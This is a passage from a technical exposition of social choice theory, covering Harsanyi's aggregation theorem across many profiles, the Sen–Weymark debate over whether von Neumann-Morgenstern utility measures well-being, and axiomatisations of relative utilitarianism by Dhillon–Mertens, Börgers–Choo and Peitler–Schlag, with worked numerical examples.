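Raschka gives a different argument for the plain sum, using only strong Pareto, continuity and a condition called *stability*. Suppose that Ann and Ben start at the same level and that a change makes Ann worse off and Ben better off. Stability requires that, if Ben's gain differs from Ann's loss, a tiny adjustment to his gain must not turn a strict social preference against the change into a strict preference for it. A prioritarian might oppose a loss of 1 for Ann when Ben gains 1.99 but favour it when he gains 2.01, and Raschka objects that such fine distinctions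 are hard to justify and to agree on. But utilitarians distinguish just as finely between gains of 0.99 and 1.01, and stability allows this because it makes an exception when the gain equals the loss. A prioritarian has little reason to accept a condition with exactly this exception.

Full comparability alone does not rule out a misery threshold. Suppose that alternative z gives everyone a barely tolerable life, and that society counts utility double whenever it falls below the person's own utility in z. Rescaling and shifting everyone's utilities in the same way also moves the threshold, so the social ranking stays the same. But the ranking of two other alternatives, x and y, depends on people's utilities in z, which violates independence.

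## Expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem across many profiles

The theorems so far directly assume which comparisons between people society may use. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum without such an assumption. He instead assumed that individuals and society have preferences over lotteries that obey expected utility theory, so each has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

### The theorem for one profile

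Let U be a profile of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities on a set of lotteries, and let W be a utility function of the same kind for society. Harsanyi's theorem is that if Pareto indifference holds, there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

W(p) = Σ aᵢUᵢ(p) + b for every lottery p.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, found fault with Harsanyi's own proofs and gave a short replacement:

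1. Let K be the set of utility lists U(p) that the lotteries produce. A lottery that leads to p with probability t and to q otherwise has the list tU(p) + (1 − t)U(q), so K is convex.
2. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same social utility. So W(p) = F(U(p)) for some function F on K.
3. Individual and social utilities both average over probabilities, so F(tu + (1 − t)v) = tF(u) + (1 − t)F(v) for all lists u and v in K. On a convex set, only a linear function plus a constant has this property.

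Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, since it does not require society to favour what people prefer. Under strong Pareto, some set of positive weights always fits, but others may fit too. If Ann and Ben have identical utilities, for example, then a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ = (a₁ + a₂)U₁, so only the sum of their weights matters. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) all give the same social utility.

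The same problem can arise when nobody's preferences coincide. In the example from the first section, the utilities for x, y and z were 6, 5 and 0 for Ann, 0, 5 and 3 for Ben, and 3, 0 and 4 for Cleo. Suppose society adds them, which gives 9, 10 and 7. Weights of 6, 1 and −7 give 15, 35 and −25. These numbers are 20 times the plain sums minus 165, so they represent exactly the same social preferences over lotteries, although Cleo's weight is now negative. The reason is that

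14 × Ann's utility + 19 × Ben's + 27 × Cleo's = 165

in x, y and z alike, and therefore in every lottery over them. Adding a multiple of this combination changes the weights but not the ranking.

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states that the weights in Harsanyi's formula are unique only if the individual utilities are affinely independent, which means that nobody's utility is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. Equivalently, for each person there must be two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. With n people, this requires at least n + 1 outcomes, so three people can never meet the condition with lotteries over only three outcomes.

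### Weights that belong to the profile

Even when the weights are unique, they hold only for a single profile. Suppose Cleo's utilities double to 6, 0 and 8, while everyone's preferences over lotteries stay the same. Society may keep its own preferences, which weights of (1, 1, ½) now represent. Or it may keep the weights at (1, 1, 1), in which case x overtakes y by 12 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem applies to each profile separately, so it permits both responses.

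Sen objected in 1986 that this is not yet an axiomatisation of utilitarianism. He asked for a theorem that determines the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to. Separately, he wanted the individual utilities to have a meaning of their own.

Harsanyi claimed in 1977 that his theorem leads to the rule of maximising average utility. Coulhon and Mongin reply that it cannot, because anonymity has no meaning for a single profile. Assuming midway through the proof that the function F treats everyone symmetrically does not help either, because, as Mongin points out, F depends on the profile and could be symmetric only by chance.

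### A rule that returns social utilities

Coulhon and Mongin gave the first version of the theorem for many profiles. Their rule assigns a social utility function, not just a social ranking, to every profile of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. They assume Pareto indifference and a strong form of independence, under which the social utility of a lottery depends only on the individual utilities from that lottery. These conditions imply that the same function F turns individual utilities into social utility in every profile. The third step of the proof above then shows that F is linear, so the weights and the constant are the same for all profiles, and anonymity makes the weights equal across individuals.

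Coulhon and Mongin's independence condition rules out changes in social utility between profiles even when they make no difference to any ranking. Suppose society adds individual utilities in one profile, and in another adds them and doubles the total. It ranks lotteries by the sum in both profiles, so ordinary independence allows this, but Coulhon and Mongin's condition forbids it. This restriction gives them a stronger conclusion. With anonymity, differences in social utility are proportional to differences in the sum of individual utilities, so society can compare the sizes of two social improvements as well as rank alternatives.

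Mongin later conceded that critics could object that the condition demands too much information, and that the unusual framework made the result hard to compare with other characterisations of utilitarianism. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, generalises the setting differently, to a planner who is unsure of people's utilities and so works with a set of possible utility functions for each person.

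### One set of weights for all profiles

In 1994 Mongin proved the theorem for ordinary social welfare functionals, which return only a ranking. The domain consists of all profiles of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities on the lotteries over some set of outcomes. There must be at least three outcomes, so that the lotteries span two dimensions. The functional must satisfy independence and Pareto indifference, and for every profile the social ranking of lotteries must obey expected utility theory. This last requirement has two parts:

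- *Continuity*: sufficiently small changes in the probabilities do not reverse a strict social preference.
- The *mixing axiom*: p is at least as good as q exactly when a lottery that leads to p with probability t, and otherwise to r, is at least as good as one that leads to q with probability t, and otherwise to r. This must hold for every lottery r and every positive t.

The mixing axiom, which economists usually call "independence", concerns different lotteries within one profile. It is unrelated to Arrow's condition of that name, which concerns the same lotteries in different profiles.

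Mongin's Proposition 1 is that there are then weights a₁, …, aₙ, the same for all profiles, such that society ranks p at least as high as q exactly when

Σ aᵢUᵢ(p) ≥ Σ aᵢUᵢ(q).

The weights are unique up to a common positive factor. With Pareto indifference alone, they may be negative, or all zero if society is always indifferent. If p is socially at least as good as q whenever nobody is worse off in p, no weight is negative. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive.

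The proof goes from lotteries to utility lists and then applies expected utility theory to the lists themselves.

1. Independence and Pareto indifference yield welfarism, so one ordering of utility lists settles every social comparison. The usual proof needs some care here, because a mixture of two lotteries must have a utility between theirs. With at least three outcomes, there is always another lottery whose utilities we can choose freely.
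2. The ordering of lists inherits the mixing axiom. For any lists u, v and w, we choose a profile in which lotteries p, q and r have exactly these lists. Mixing p with r then produces the list tu + (1 − t)w, and mixing q with r produces tv + (1 − t)w. Society ranks the two mixtures as it ranks p and q, so the ordering ranks the two mixed lists as it ranks u and v. A similar argument covers continuity.
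3. By the expected utility theorem, a function G that preserves mixtures represents the ordering. As in Harsanyi's case, such a function is linear plus a constant, and its coefficients are the weights.

In step 3, G is defined for all possible utility lists, whereas F was defined only for the lists that occur in one profile. This restores the uniqueness of the weights. If Ann and Ben have the same utilities in one profile, the social ranking in that profile determines only the sum of their weights. But the functional must also rank lotteries in profiles where Ann and Ben disagree, and those rankings determine the weights separately.

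Mongin's theorem therefore meets Sen's demand for weights that do not depend on the utilities. It does not determine the weights, but adding anonymity, which we can state now that we have many profiles, makes them equal.

### Why expected utility implies unit comparability

Mongin states none of his conditions in terms of comparisons between people, yet ranking options by a weighted sum with two or more positive weights involves comparing people's gains. He traces these comparisons to the mixing axiom. He proves that, given welfarism, society's ordering of utility lists satisfies the mixing axiom if and only if it satisfies unit comparability.

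Suppose first that unit comparability holds. Multiplying all utilities by t and adding (1 − t)wᵢ to each person i's utility turns u and v into tu + (1 − t)w and tv + (1 − t)w. This is a common rescaling with separate shifts, so it preserves the ranking, as the mixing axiom requires.

For the converse, suppose the mixing axiom holds, and take any positive number β and any list of shifts α = (α₁, …, αₙ). We need to show that βu + α and βv + α are ranked in the same order as u and v.

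- If β is less than 1, we mix u and v with the list α/(1 − β), giving u and v the weight β. The results are βu + α and βv + α.
- If β is at least 1, we note that mixing 2βu with the zero list, with weight 1/(2β) on 2βu, gives u. The same mixture turns 2βv into v. So 2βu ranks against 2βv as u ranks against v. Mixing both in equal parts with 2α then gives βu + α and βv + α.

For example, suppose we want to add 4 to Ann's utility in (1, 5) and (2, 3) without changing their ranking. Doubling both lists gives (2, 10) and (4, 6). Mixing each equally with (8, 0) then gives (5, 5) and (6, 3).

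The mixing axiom is demanding enough to rule out maximin. Applied to people's expected utilities, maximin ranks (2, 2) above (1, 9), because the lower utility is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Mixing each equally with (9, 1) gives (5.5, 1.5) and (5, 5), and maximin ranks the second of these higher. A society that follows both maximin and expected utility theory must therefore give up independence or Pareto indifference.

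Mongin thinks the theorem is most convincing when used in this negative way. If someone accepts independence and strong Pareto, and regards expected utility theory as part of rationality for both individuals and society, they cannot consistently switch to maximin, or reject all comparisons between persons, when judging the distribution of income.

Critics have suspected the theorem of circularity, since a conclusion that compares people's interests must rest on premises that already contain such comparisons. John Broome traced them to the assumption that the social ranking is complete. If society can rank any two lotteries, it can rank a pair in which one is better for Ann and the other for Ben, which already involves weighing their interests against each other. The theorem is still informative because it shows that this weighing must take a utilitarian form. Mongin agrees that the premises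 contain comparisons but doubts that they all come from completeness. The lemma does not use completeness, and the framework also gives society utility functions when it could have given only preferences.

### How dictatorship returns

Mongin's Proposition 3 shows how much the form of the functional depends on the utility functions. If the domain, independence and strong Pareto are kept, but non-comparability replaces expected utility for society, the functional must be dictatorial.

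Non-comparability implies unit comparability, so the hyperplane proof gives weak weighted utilitarianism. As before, rescaling each person's utility separately then rules out positive weights for two or more people. This step requires a profile in which Ann prefers p to q, everyone else prefers q to p, and p has the higher weighted sum. The domain contains such a profile.

Having individuals supply von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is therefore not enough to solve Arrow's problem. Mongin describes two solutions. Society may use unit comparability, or it may itself obey expected utility theory without adopting an explicit rule about comparisons. By the lemma, the second option includes unit comparability.

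Both options require the social ranking to depend on something other than preferences. If Cleo's utilities double, her choices among lotteries stay the same, but a sum with constant weights counts her gains twice as much. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) fix everyone's preferences over lotteries and vary only the von Neumann-Morgenstern functions that represent them. They assume that these preferences are diverse enough for any three utility lists to occur somewhere, and they replace Pareto indifference with a neutrality condition that links the different representations. They again obtain one set of weights, but the weighted sum can rank lotteries differently from one profile to the next, even though everyone's preferences are the same in all of them.

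Choices alone do not determine which of these profiles is right. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two groups of equal size and two options, a and b, where b has utility 0 for everyone. In one group, 90% of people have utility 1 for a and the rest have −1. In the other, 30% have 1 and 70% have −1. Adding the two group averages gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a ranks above b. If the second group's utilities for a are 3 and −3 instead, the total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and b ranks above a. Everyone makes the same choices in both cases, so anyone who applies Mongin's theorem must have some other reason for picking one utility function per person.

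### Utility under risk and well-being

Sen's other demand was for an account of what the utilities mean. A von Neumann-Morgenstern function represents a person's choices under risk, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, and Sen saw no reason why the function should measure that. He concluded that Harsanyi had proved a representation theorem about linearity rather than anything about utilitarianism.

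Suppose, for example, that we have some independent measure of well-being, and that each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann is then indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100, because the certain outcome has utility 5 and the gamble has expected utility (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Consider three alternatives for Ann and Ben:

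| | Well-being | Total well-being | Utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (100, 0) | 100 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| y | (64, 36) | 100 | (8, 6) | 14 |
| z | (36, 36) | 72 | (6, 6) | 12 |

A society that adds von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. It prefers z to x, although z contains less total well-being, because z is much better for the person who is worse off. A small gain in well-being counts five times as much for someone at level 4 as for someone at level 100. This society is therefore prioritarian about well-being, whereas Bentham would have ranked x above z.

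John Weymark generalised the objection in 1991. Expected utility theory starts from an ordering of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of a person's expected utility represents the same ordering. We could describe Ann's preferences equally well by the square of her expected utility, which is 25 for the gamble above. If we did this for everyone, the formula for the same social ranking would be a sum of square roots. Whether the formula looks linear therefore depends on which functions we choose to represent people's preferences, which the axioms do not determine.

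The objection also applies to the multi-profile theorem. Mongin notes that his version at least avoids the problem for society, since it refers to society's preferences over lotteries and not to a particular social utility function. He defends using von Neumann-Morgenstern functions for individuals, arguing that they preserve a standard measure of risk aversion, which an observer might want to know. But whether these functions measure the intensity of people's preferences is, he says, perhaps the most vexing question his reconstruction leaves unsolved. He adds that most decision theorists think they do not, and that the experimental evidence largely supports this view.

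### Replies to Sen and Weymark

In 1976 Sen said that his own welfare numbers came from introspection, and he suspected that Harsanyi's comparisons between people did too. Harsanyi hardly engaged with this objection. In a 1977 rejoinder, he argued that if society maximises a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call these utilities "welfare" is a "camouflage operation" that hides its utilitarianism.

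Broome gave a fuller defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He doubted that we have a precise idea of how much better one outcome is than another, apart from how such differences count when we weigh them against each other. Choices under risk involve this kind of weighing. When Ann is indifferent between 25 and the gamble, the step from 0 to 25 counts as much for her as the step from 25 to 100. On Broome's view, we may take this to mean that the two steps improve her good equally, so that her good is measured by the square roots of these numbers rather than the numbers themselves.

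Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not find their proposal sufficient.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about words. She suggests that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better, but several numerical scales fitted their use of "well-being" equally well. If so, Harsanyi chose one of the admissible ways to make the term precise, rather than confusing well-being with something else. Greaves accepts a different criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of well-being, not an equally weighted one.

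Broome's and Greaves's replies may settle what to call the ranking in the example, but they don't change it. Under either description, society prefers z to x because Ann and Ben dislike risk. It is a substantive question whether people's caution about their own prospects should determine how much one person may lose for another's benefit. Prioritarians must reject one of Harsanyi's axioms if they want to give the worse off more or less priority than people's risk aversion implies.

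Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without assuming from the start that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures well-being. They think it begs the question to assume that choices between even-chance lotteries reveal differences in well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's well-being. The only link they initially assume between well-being and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is that, for each person, both rank riskless outcomes the same way. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking by total well-being to lotteries while obeying expected utility theory and Pareto indifference.

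The square-root example violates this assumption. Suppose the utilitarian had such an extension. By Harsanyi's theorem, the value of an outcome would then be a weighted sum of the square roots of Ann's and Ben's well-being, up to a constant. The utilitarian is indifferent between (100, 0) and (0, 100), so the weights must be equal. But the utilitarian is also indifferent between (100, 0) and (64, 36), whose square roots sum to 10 and 14 respectively.

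The general proof rests on an equation of the form

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ),

where zᵢ is person i's well-being. The left side is the utilitarian's value for lotteries, which must rise with total well-being, and the right side comes from Harsanyi's theorem. If we raise Ann's well-being by some amount and lower Ben's by the same amount, the left side does not change. So Ann's gain on the right must equal Ben's loss, whatever levels they start from. The functions must therefore rise equally fast everywhere, which makes them linear, and well-being is itself a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. It follows that anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, ranks riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. The weights are positive under strong Pareto but need not be equal. The theorem also requires people's well-being to vary with enough independence, which could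 fail if all goods were public and two people had the same tastes.

Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would call their crucial assumption irrelevant to utilitarian ethics. But a utilitarian who accepts the square-root example can consistently rank lotteries by adding up each person's certainty equivalent, the certain level of well-being that the person considers as good as the lottery. This ranking agrees with the sum of well-being when there is no risk, and it satisfies strong Pareto. It violates the mixing axiom because (100, 0) and (0, 100) both total 100, but an even chance of either is worth only 25 to each person, a total of 50. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument therefore succeeds against Sen only if he accepts both expected utility theory for society and the Pareto condition for lotteries. They acknowledge that both have serious critics, but consider that debate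 separate from whether Harsanyi's theorem concerns utilitarianism at all.

### Deriving expected utility

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, do not assume expected utility for anybody. They describe a social prospect as a table with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world. Each entry is that person's utility in that state.

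Their result depends mainly on two conditions. If two prospects differ only in Ben's row, society must rank them as Ben does, a form of the Pareto condition applied before anyone knows which state will occur. If they differ only in one column, society must rank them as it would if it knew that this state had occurred. The social ranking must also be continuous and rise with every number in the table.

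Here are three prospects that depend on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B differ only in Ben's row. If he is indifferent between winning on heads and winning on tails, the condition on rows requires society to be indifferent between A and B, although B guarantees an equal outcome and A an unequal one. The condition therefore excludes a concern for equal outcomes. A and C differ only if the coin lands tails. If society doesn't care which of the two gets the 1 in that case, the condition on columns requires it to be indifferent between A and C, although A gives Ben a fair chance and C gives him none. This excludes a concern for equal chances. Peter Diamond raised this second kind of case against Harsanyi in 1967.

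The four conditions imply that society ranks prospects by adding up a separate function for every cell of the table. Mongin and Pivato then require society's ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. The sum becomes

Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢₛ),

where xᵢₛ is person i's utility in state s, vᵢ is an increasing function, and the weights πₛ act as probabilities. Society thus maximises the expected value of a sum, and each individual maximises the expected value of vᵢ. The probabilities are the same for everyone, so the conditions cannot all hold if people disagree about how likely the states are.

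Mongin and Pivato consider this the strongest existing form of Harsanyi's theorem. They conclude that the argument for adding utilities needs much weaker assumptions than Harsanyi made, but that his conclusion is inseparable from expected utility theory, since anyone who accepts the weaker conditions is committed to both. The derivation does not answer Sen's objection, because the functions vᵢ may be curved. If the numbers in the table measure well-being, the formula is then a sum of transformed well-being and may give priority to the worse off.

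### Small violations of the Pareto condition

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when a planner follows the Pareto condition only approximately. The approximate condition is that whenever nobody is worse off in p than in q, society's utility for p is at least its utility for q minus a fixed number ε. This holds if and only if some weighted sum of individual utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, never differs from society's utility by more than ε/2. If the condition applies only when everyone is indifferent between p and q, the same result holds with weights of any sign.

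One of Nascimento's examples has two people and three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Society | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both people are indifferent between outcomes 2 and 3, but society prefers 3 by 0.1. Multiplying the second person's utility by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each within 0.05 of society's utility. No weighted sum comes closer. But if society's utility for outcome 2 is 0 instead of 0.9, the violation is as large as the whole range of society's utilities. The best approximation is then off by 0.5, no better than a constant that ignores both people.

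To guarantee that every weight is positive, Nascimento needs a condition that also restricts sequences of lotteries, because strong Pareto relaxed in the same way is too weak.

The bound applies to society's utility function, not to the weights. The weights may be far from unique even when the Pareto condition holds exactly, as in the earlier example with weights of 6, 1 and −7. Nascimento also takes the individual utilities as fixed, so the result does not limit how much the weights may change from one profile to another.

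## Fixing the weights by each person's best and worst outcomes

*Relative utilitarianism* fixes the utility units, which anonymity leaves open, by setting each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility to 0 for their worst alternative and 1 for their best. It then ranks alternatives by the unweighted sum of these utilities. Anyone who is indifferent among all the alternatives gets 0 for each.

In the example from the first section, utilities run from 0 to 6 for Ann, from 0 to 5 for Ben and from 0 to 4 for Cleo, so we divide them by 6, 5 and 4:

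| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| y | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 1.83 |
| z | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

On the original scales, this is a weighted sum with weights of 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4. In general, person i's weight is

λᵢ = 1 / (highest Uᵢ − lowest Uᵢ).

If Cleo's utilities double, her weight halves and the social ranking stays the same. Relative utilitarianism therefore satisfies non-comparability and depends only on people's preferences over lotteries. It also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and its social preferences obey expected utility theory. Since it is not dictatorial, it must violate independence.

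### How a third alternative changes the ranking

Consider two people whose utilities already run from 0 to 1:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

Here x wins. If Ann's utility for y rises to 1/2, the sum for y becomes 3/2 and y wins, even though Ann still prefers x to y and Ben still prefers y to x. This violates Arrow's independence condition.

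The weaker condition for utilities fails too. Suppose Ann's original utilities for x and y stay at 1 and 0, but her utility for z falls from 0 to −1. Rescaling (1, 0, −1) to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1/2, 0), so y again overtakes x. Ann's weight has halved only because z, already the worst alternative for both people, became even worse for her.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) open *Relative Utilitarianism* by explaining why such violations are unavoidable if we can compare people only through their preferences. Evidence about whose preference is stronger must then involve other alternatives, which independence excludes.

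### The toys and the sick child

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from Pearce (2021) to argue for relaxing independence. We have to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children, and four of the five prefer x. We then learn that these four would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure, and would die a long and terrifying death under x. Almost anyone would now choose y, although no child's ranking of x and y has changed.

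Peitler and Schlag add four conceivable alternatives. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Each child's scale now runs from their own death, at 0, to surviving with 1,001 toys, at 1. Suppose that one toy is worth 0.001 on this scale and that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under y. The sums are then 4 for x and 4.995 for y. If x and y were the only alternatives, each child's scale would run from the worse of the two to the better, and x would win 4 to 1. Relative utilitarianism is the same as majority voting when there are two alternatives and nobody is indifferent.

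The example is a strong objection to Arrow's condition, which allows society to use only the rankings of x and y, but a weaker objection to the utility version. If we could already compare the children's utilities, we would assign a large number to the fifth child's loss and small ones to the others' gains, and would not need the extra alternatives. We can therefore either build comparisons into the utility numbers from the start or derive them from preferences over a wider set of alternatives.

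### Redundant alternatives

Dhillon and Mertens keep independence only for *redundant* alternatives. Given everyone's preferences, an alternative a is redundant relative to a set B that does not contain it if there is a single lottery over B that every person finds exactly as good as a. For example, suppose B contains p, with utilities of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and q, with 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben. An alternative with utilities (0.7, 0.3) is redundant, because both people find it as good as a 70% chance of p and a 30% chance of q. An alternative with utilities (0.7, 0.7) is not redundant, because every lottery over p and q gives utilities that add up to 1.

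Their axiom, *independence of redundant alternatives*, applies when each person has the same preferences over the lotteries on some set S in two profiles, and all alternatives outside S are redundant relative to S in both. Society must then also have the same preferences over those lotteries in both profiles, because it has the same utility lists to choose from. The axiom allows the reversal between x and y above, because z is not redundant relative to x and y. Ben considers z worse than both, and so worse than every lottery over them.

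The other axioms are anonymity, a weak monotonicity condition, continuity and a few requirements that exclude trivial or malevolent rules. Dhillon and Mertens prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. They describe their axioms as a weakening of Arrow's that mainly removes the ban on responding to the intensity of preferences.

The continuity axiom has to take an unusual form because relative utilitarianism violates ordinary continuity. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give an example with three alternatives and utilities of (1, ½ + ε, 0) for Ann and (0, ½ − ε/2, 1) for Ben. The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. For every positive ε, society considers the middle alternative best and the other two equally bad, and its preferences over lotteries are the same as if the sums were 1, 2 and 1. When ε reaches 0, society suddenly becomes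 indifferent among all three. Graciela Chichilnisky had shown in 1985 that no rule for such preferences can be anonymous, respect unanimity and be continuous in the ordinary sense.

Dhillon and Mertens need continuity because their other axioms alone would permit rules under which a person's weight depends on how many others have exactly the same preferences.

### Exchange rates between people

Börgers and Choo simplify this approach by stating the axioms in terms of exchange rates. For any lottery p, let πᵢ(p) be the probability of getting their best alternative, rather than their worst, that person i considers exactly as good as p. This is just i's utility on the scale from 0 to 1. Now take two lotteries p and q between which society is indifferent. Ann prefers p, Ben prefers q, and everyone else is indifferent. The *marginal rate of substitution* between Ann and Ben is

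(π_Ann(p) − π_Ann(q)) / (π_Ben(q) − π_Ben(p)).

If a gain of 0.2 for Ann offsets a loss of 0.1 for Ben, the rate is 2. On these scales the rate always equals λ_Ben/λ_Ann, so Ben's weight is twice Ann's. An observer could work out the rate from the choices of Ann, Ben and a social planner. Börgers and Choo present their theorem as a description of such a planner and do not argue that planners ought to satisfy the axioms.

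Under expected utility and strong Pareto, Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum for each profile. The domain is restricted to profiles in which each person's preferences are independent enough of the others' to reveal all the exchange rates. Three axioms then imply that every rate is 1, as in relative utilitarianism.

The most important is a form of *separability*, which requires the rate between two people to depend only on their own preferences. With at least three people, it implies that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. If Cleo's preferences are held fixed, Ann's rate with Cleo depends only on Ann's preferences, and Ben's rate with Cleo depends only on Ben's. These two rates determine the rate between Ann and Ben, and by separability that rate would be the same if Cleo had other preferences. So the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is always a number that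 depends only on Ann's preferences, divided by a number that depends only on Ben's. This rules out giving people extra weight because their preferences differ from everyone else's, which a planner might want to do to protect minorities.

*Invariance* rules out giving less weight to preferences the planner regards as bad taste. Suppose everyone except Ann is indifferent among a, b and c, and Ann ranks b between a and c. Then b is redundant. If Ann's utility for b changes but stays between her utilities for a and c, and her preferences over lotteries without b don't change, invariance requires her rates with everyone else to stay the same too.

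This seems to cover very few cases, but separability greatly extends its reach. Ann's weight depends only on her own preferences, so we can choose everyone else's preferences to fit the axiom. We can then turn any preferences of Ann's into any others by changing one alternative at a time, provided that the domain contains all the intermediate preferences:

| Ann's utilities | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
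| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raise c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lower d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower a | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In each step, one of the unchanged alternatives has utility 1 and another has 0, so the alternative that changes stays between them. Ann's weight is therefore the same at the end as at the start. The same argument applies to everyone, so each person's weight on the 0-to-1 scale is constant, and anonymity makes these weights equal.

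This short proof relies on an artificial domain in which no two people can ever have the same preferences. Exchanging two people's preferences produces a profile outside this domain, so Börgers and Choo need an approximate form of anonymity, for profiles that come arbitrarily close to such an exchange. They leave open whether there is a natural axiomatisation for all profiles of expected utility preferences. Amrita Dhillon proposed one with similar axioms in 1998, but Börgers and Choo found errors in both the theorem and its proof, and do not know whether the errors can be fixed.

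### Two halves of Arrow's condition

Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow. They distinguish the *menu*, which contains the alternatives that are currently available, from the larger set of all possible alternatives. Arrow's pairwise condition then follows from two separate requirements:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, in this narrower sense, means that the social ranking of the menu does not depend on preferences over alternatives outside it.
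- *Menu independence* means that removing alternatives from the menu does not change the social ranking of those that remain.

Pearce's example is a reason to doubt the first requirement. Peitler and Schlag cite Sen's example about table manners against menu independence. Someone may leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take that same apple if the basket holds another. Whether an option is fair may similarly depend on which other options are available.

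They relax each requirement in turn, using a broader notion than redundancy. An alternative a is *comparable* relative to a set B that does not contain it if each person finds a exactly as good as some lottery over B. The lottery may differ from person to person. In the earlier example, the alternative with utilities (0.7, 0.7) is comparable to p and q, because Ann finds it as good as a 70% chance of p and Ben finds it as good as a 70% chance of q. Every redundant alternative is comparable, but not the other way round. When B is finite, a is comparable exactly when nobody finds it better than everything in B or worse than everything in B.

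Both theorems assume expected utility for society, strong Pareto and anonymity. They also assume that there are enough possible alternatives, and twice the number of people plus four is enough.

| | Menu-contingent utilitarianism | Setting-contingent utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement kept in full | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence |
| Relaxed requirement | Removing comparable alternatives from the menu does not change the ranking of the rest | Preferences over comparable alternatives outside the menu do not matter, as long as these remain comparable |
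| Each person's 0 and 1 | Worst and best on the menu | Worst and best of all possible alternatives |

In each case, summing the rescaled utilities is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. Every axiom is needed. For example, if we didn't require society's preferences to satisfy expected utility, we could apply leximin to the rescaled utilities, a rule that Yves Sprumont characterised in 2013.

### The proof through polar alternatives

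The proof uses alternatives that are best for one person and worst for everybody else, which Peitler and Schlag call *polar*. It first shows that society must be indifferent among them. For the menu-contingent rule, let e be Ann's polar alternative and f Ben's, and suppose society ranks e at least as high as f.

1. We exchange Ann's and Ben's preferences. By anonymity, society still ranks e at least as high as f, although e is now best for Ben and f is best for Ann.
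2. We choose two alternatives outside the menu, e′ and f′. Preferences over them do not matter, so we can assume that everyone finds e′ as good as e, and f′ as good as f. We add both to the menu. They are comparable, so the ranking of e and f stays the same. By Pareto indifference, e′ also ranks at least as high as f′.
3. We remove e and f, which does not affect the ranking of e′ and f′. Since e and f are now outside the menu, we can change people's preferences over them so that everyone finds e as good as f′, and f as good as e′.
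4. We return e and f to the menu. By Pareto indifference, f ranks at least as high as e. When we remove e′ and f′, this ranking stays the same. But Ann now likes e best and Ben likes f best, just as they did before step 1.

Each of the two therefore ranks at least as high as the other, so society is indifferent between them. As in the proof of the welfarism theorem, additional alternatives make it possible to swap two others.

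To obtain the weights, we extend the rescaled example with a polar alternative for each person:

| | x | y | z | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

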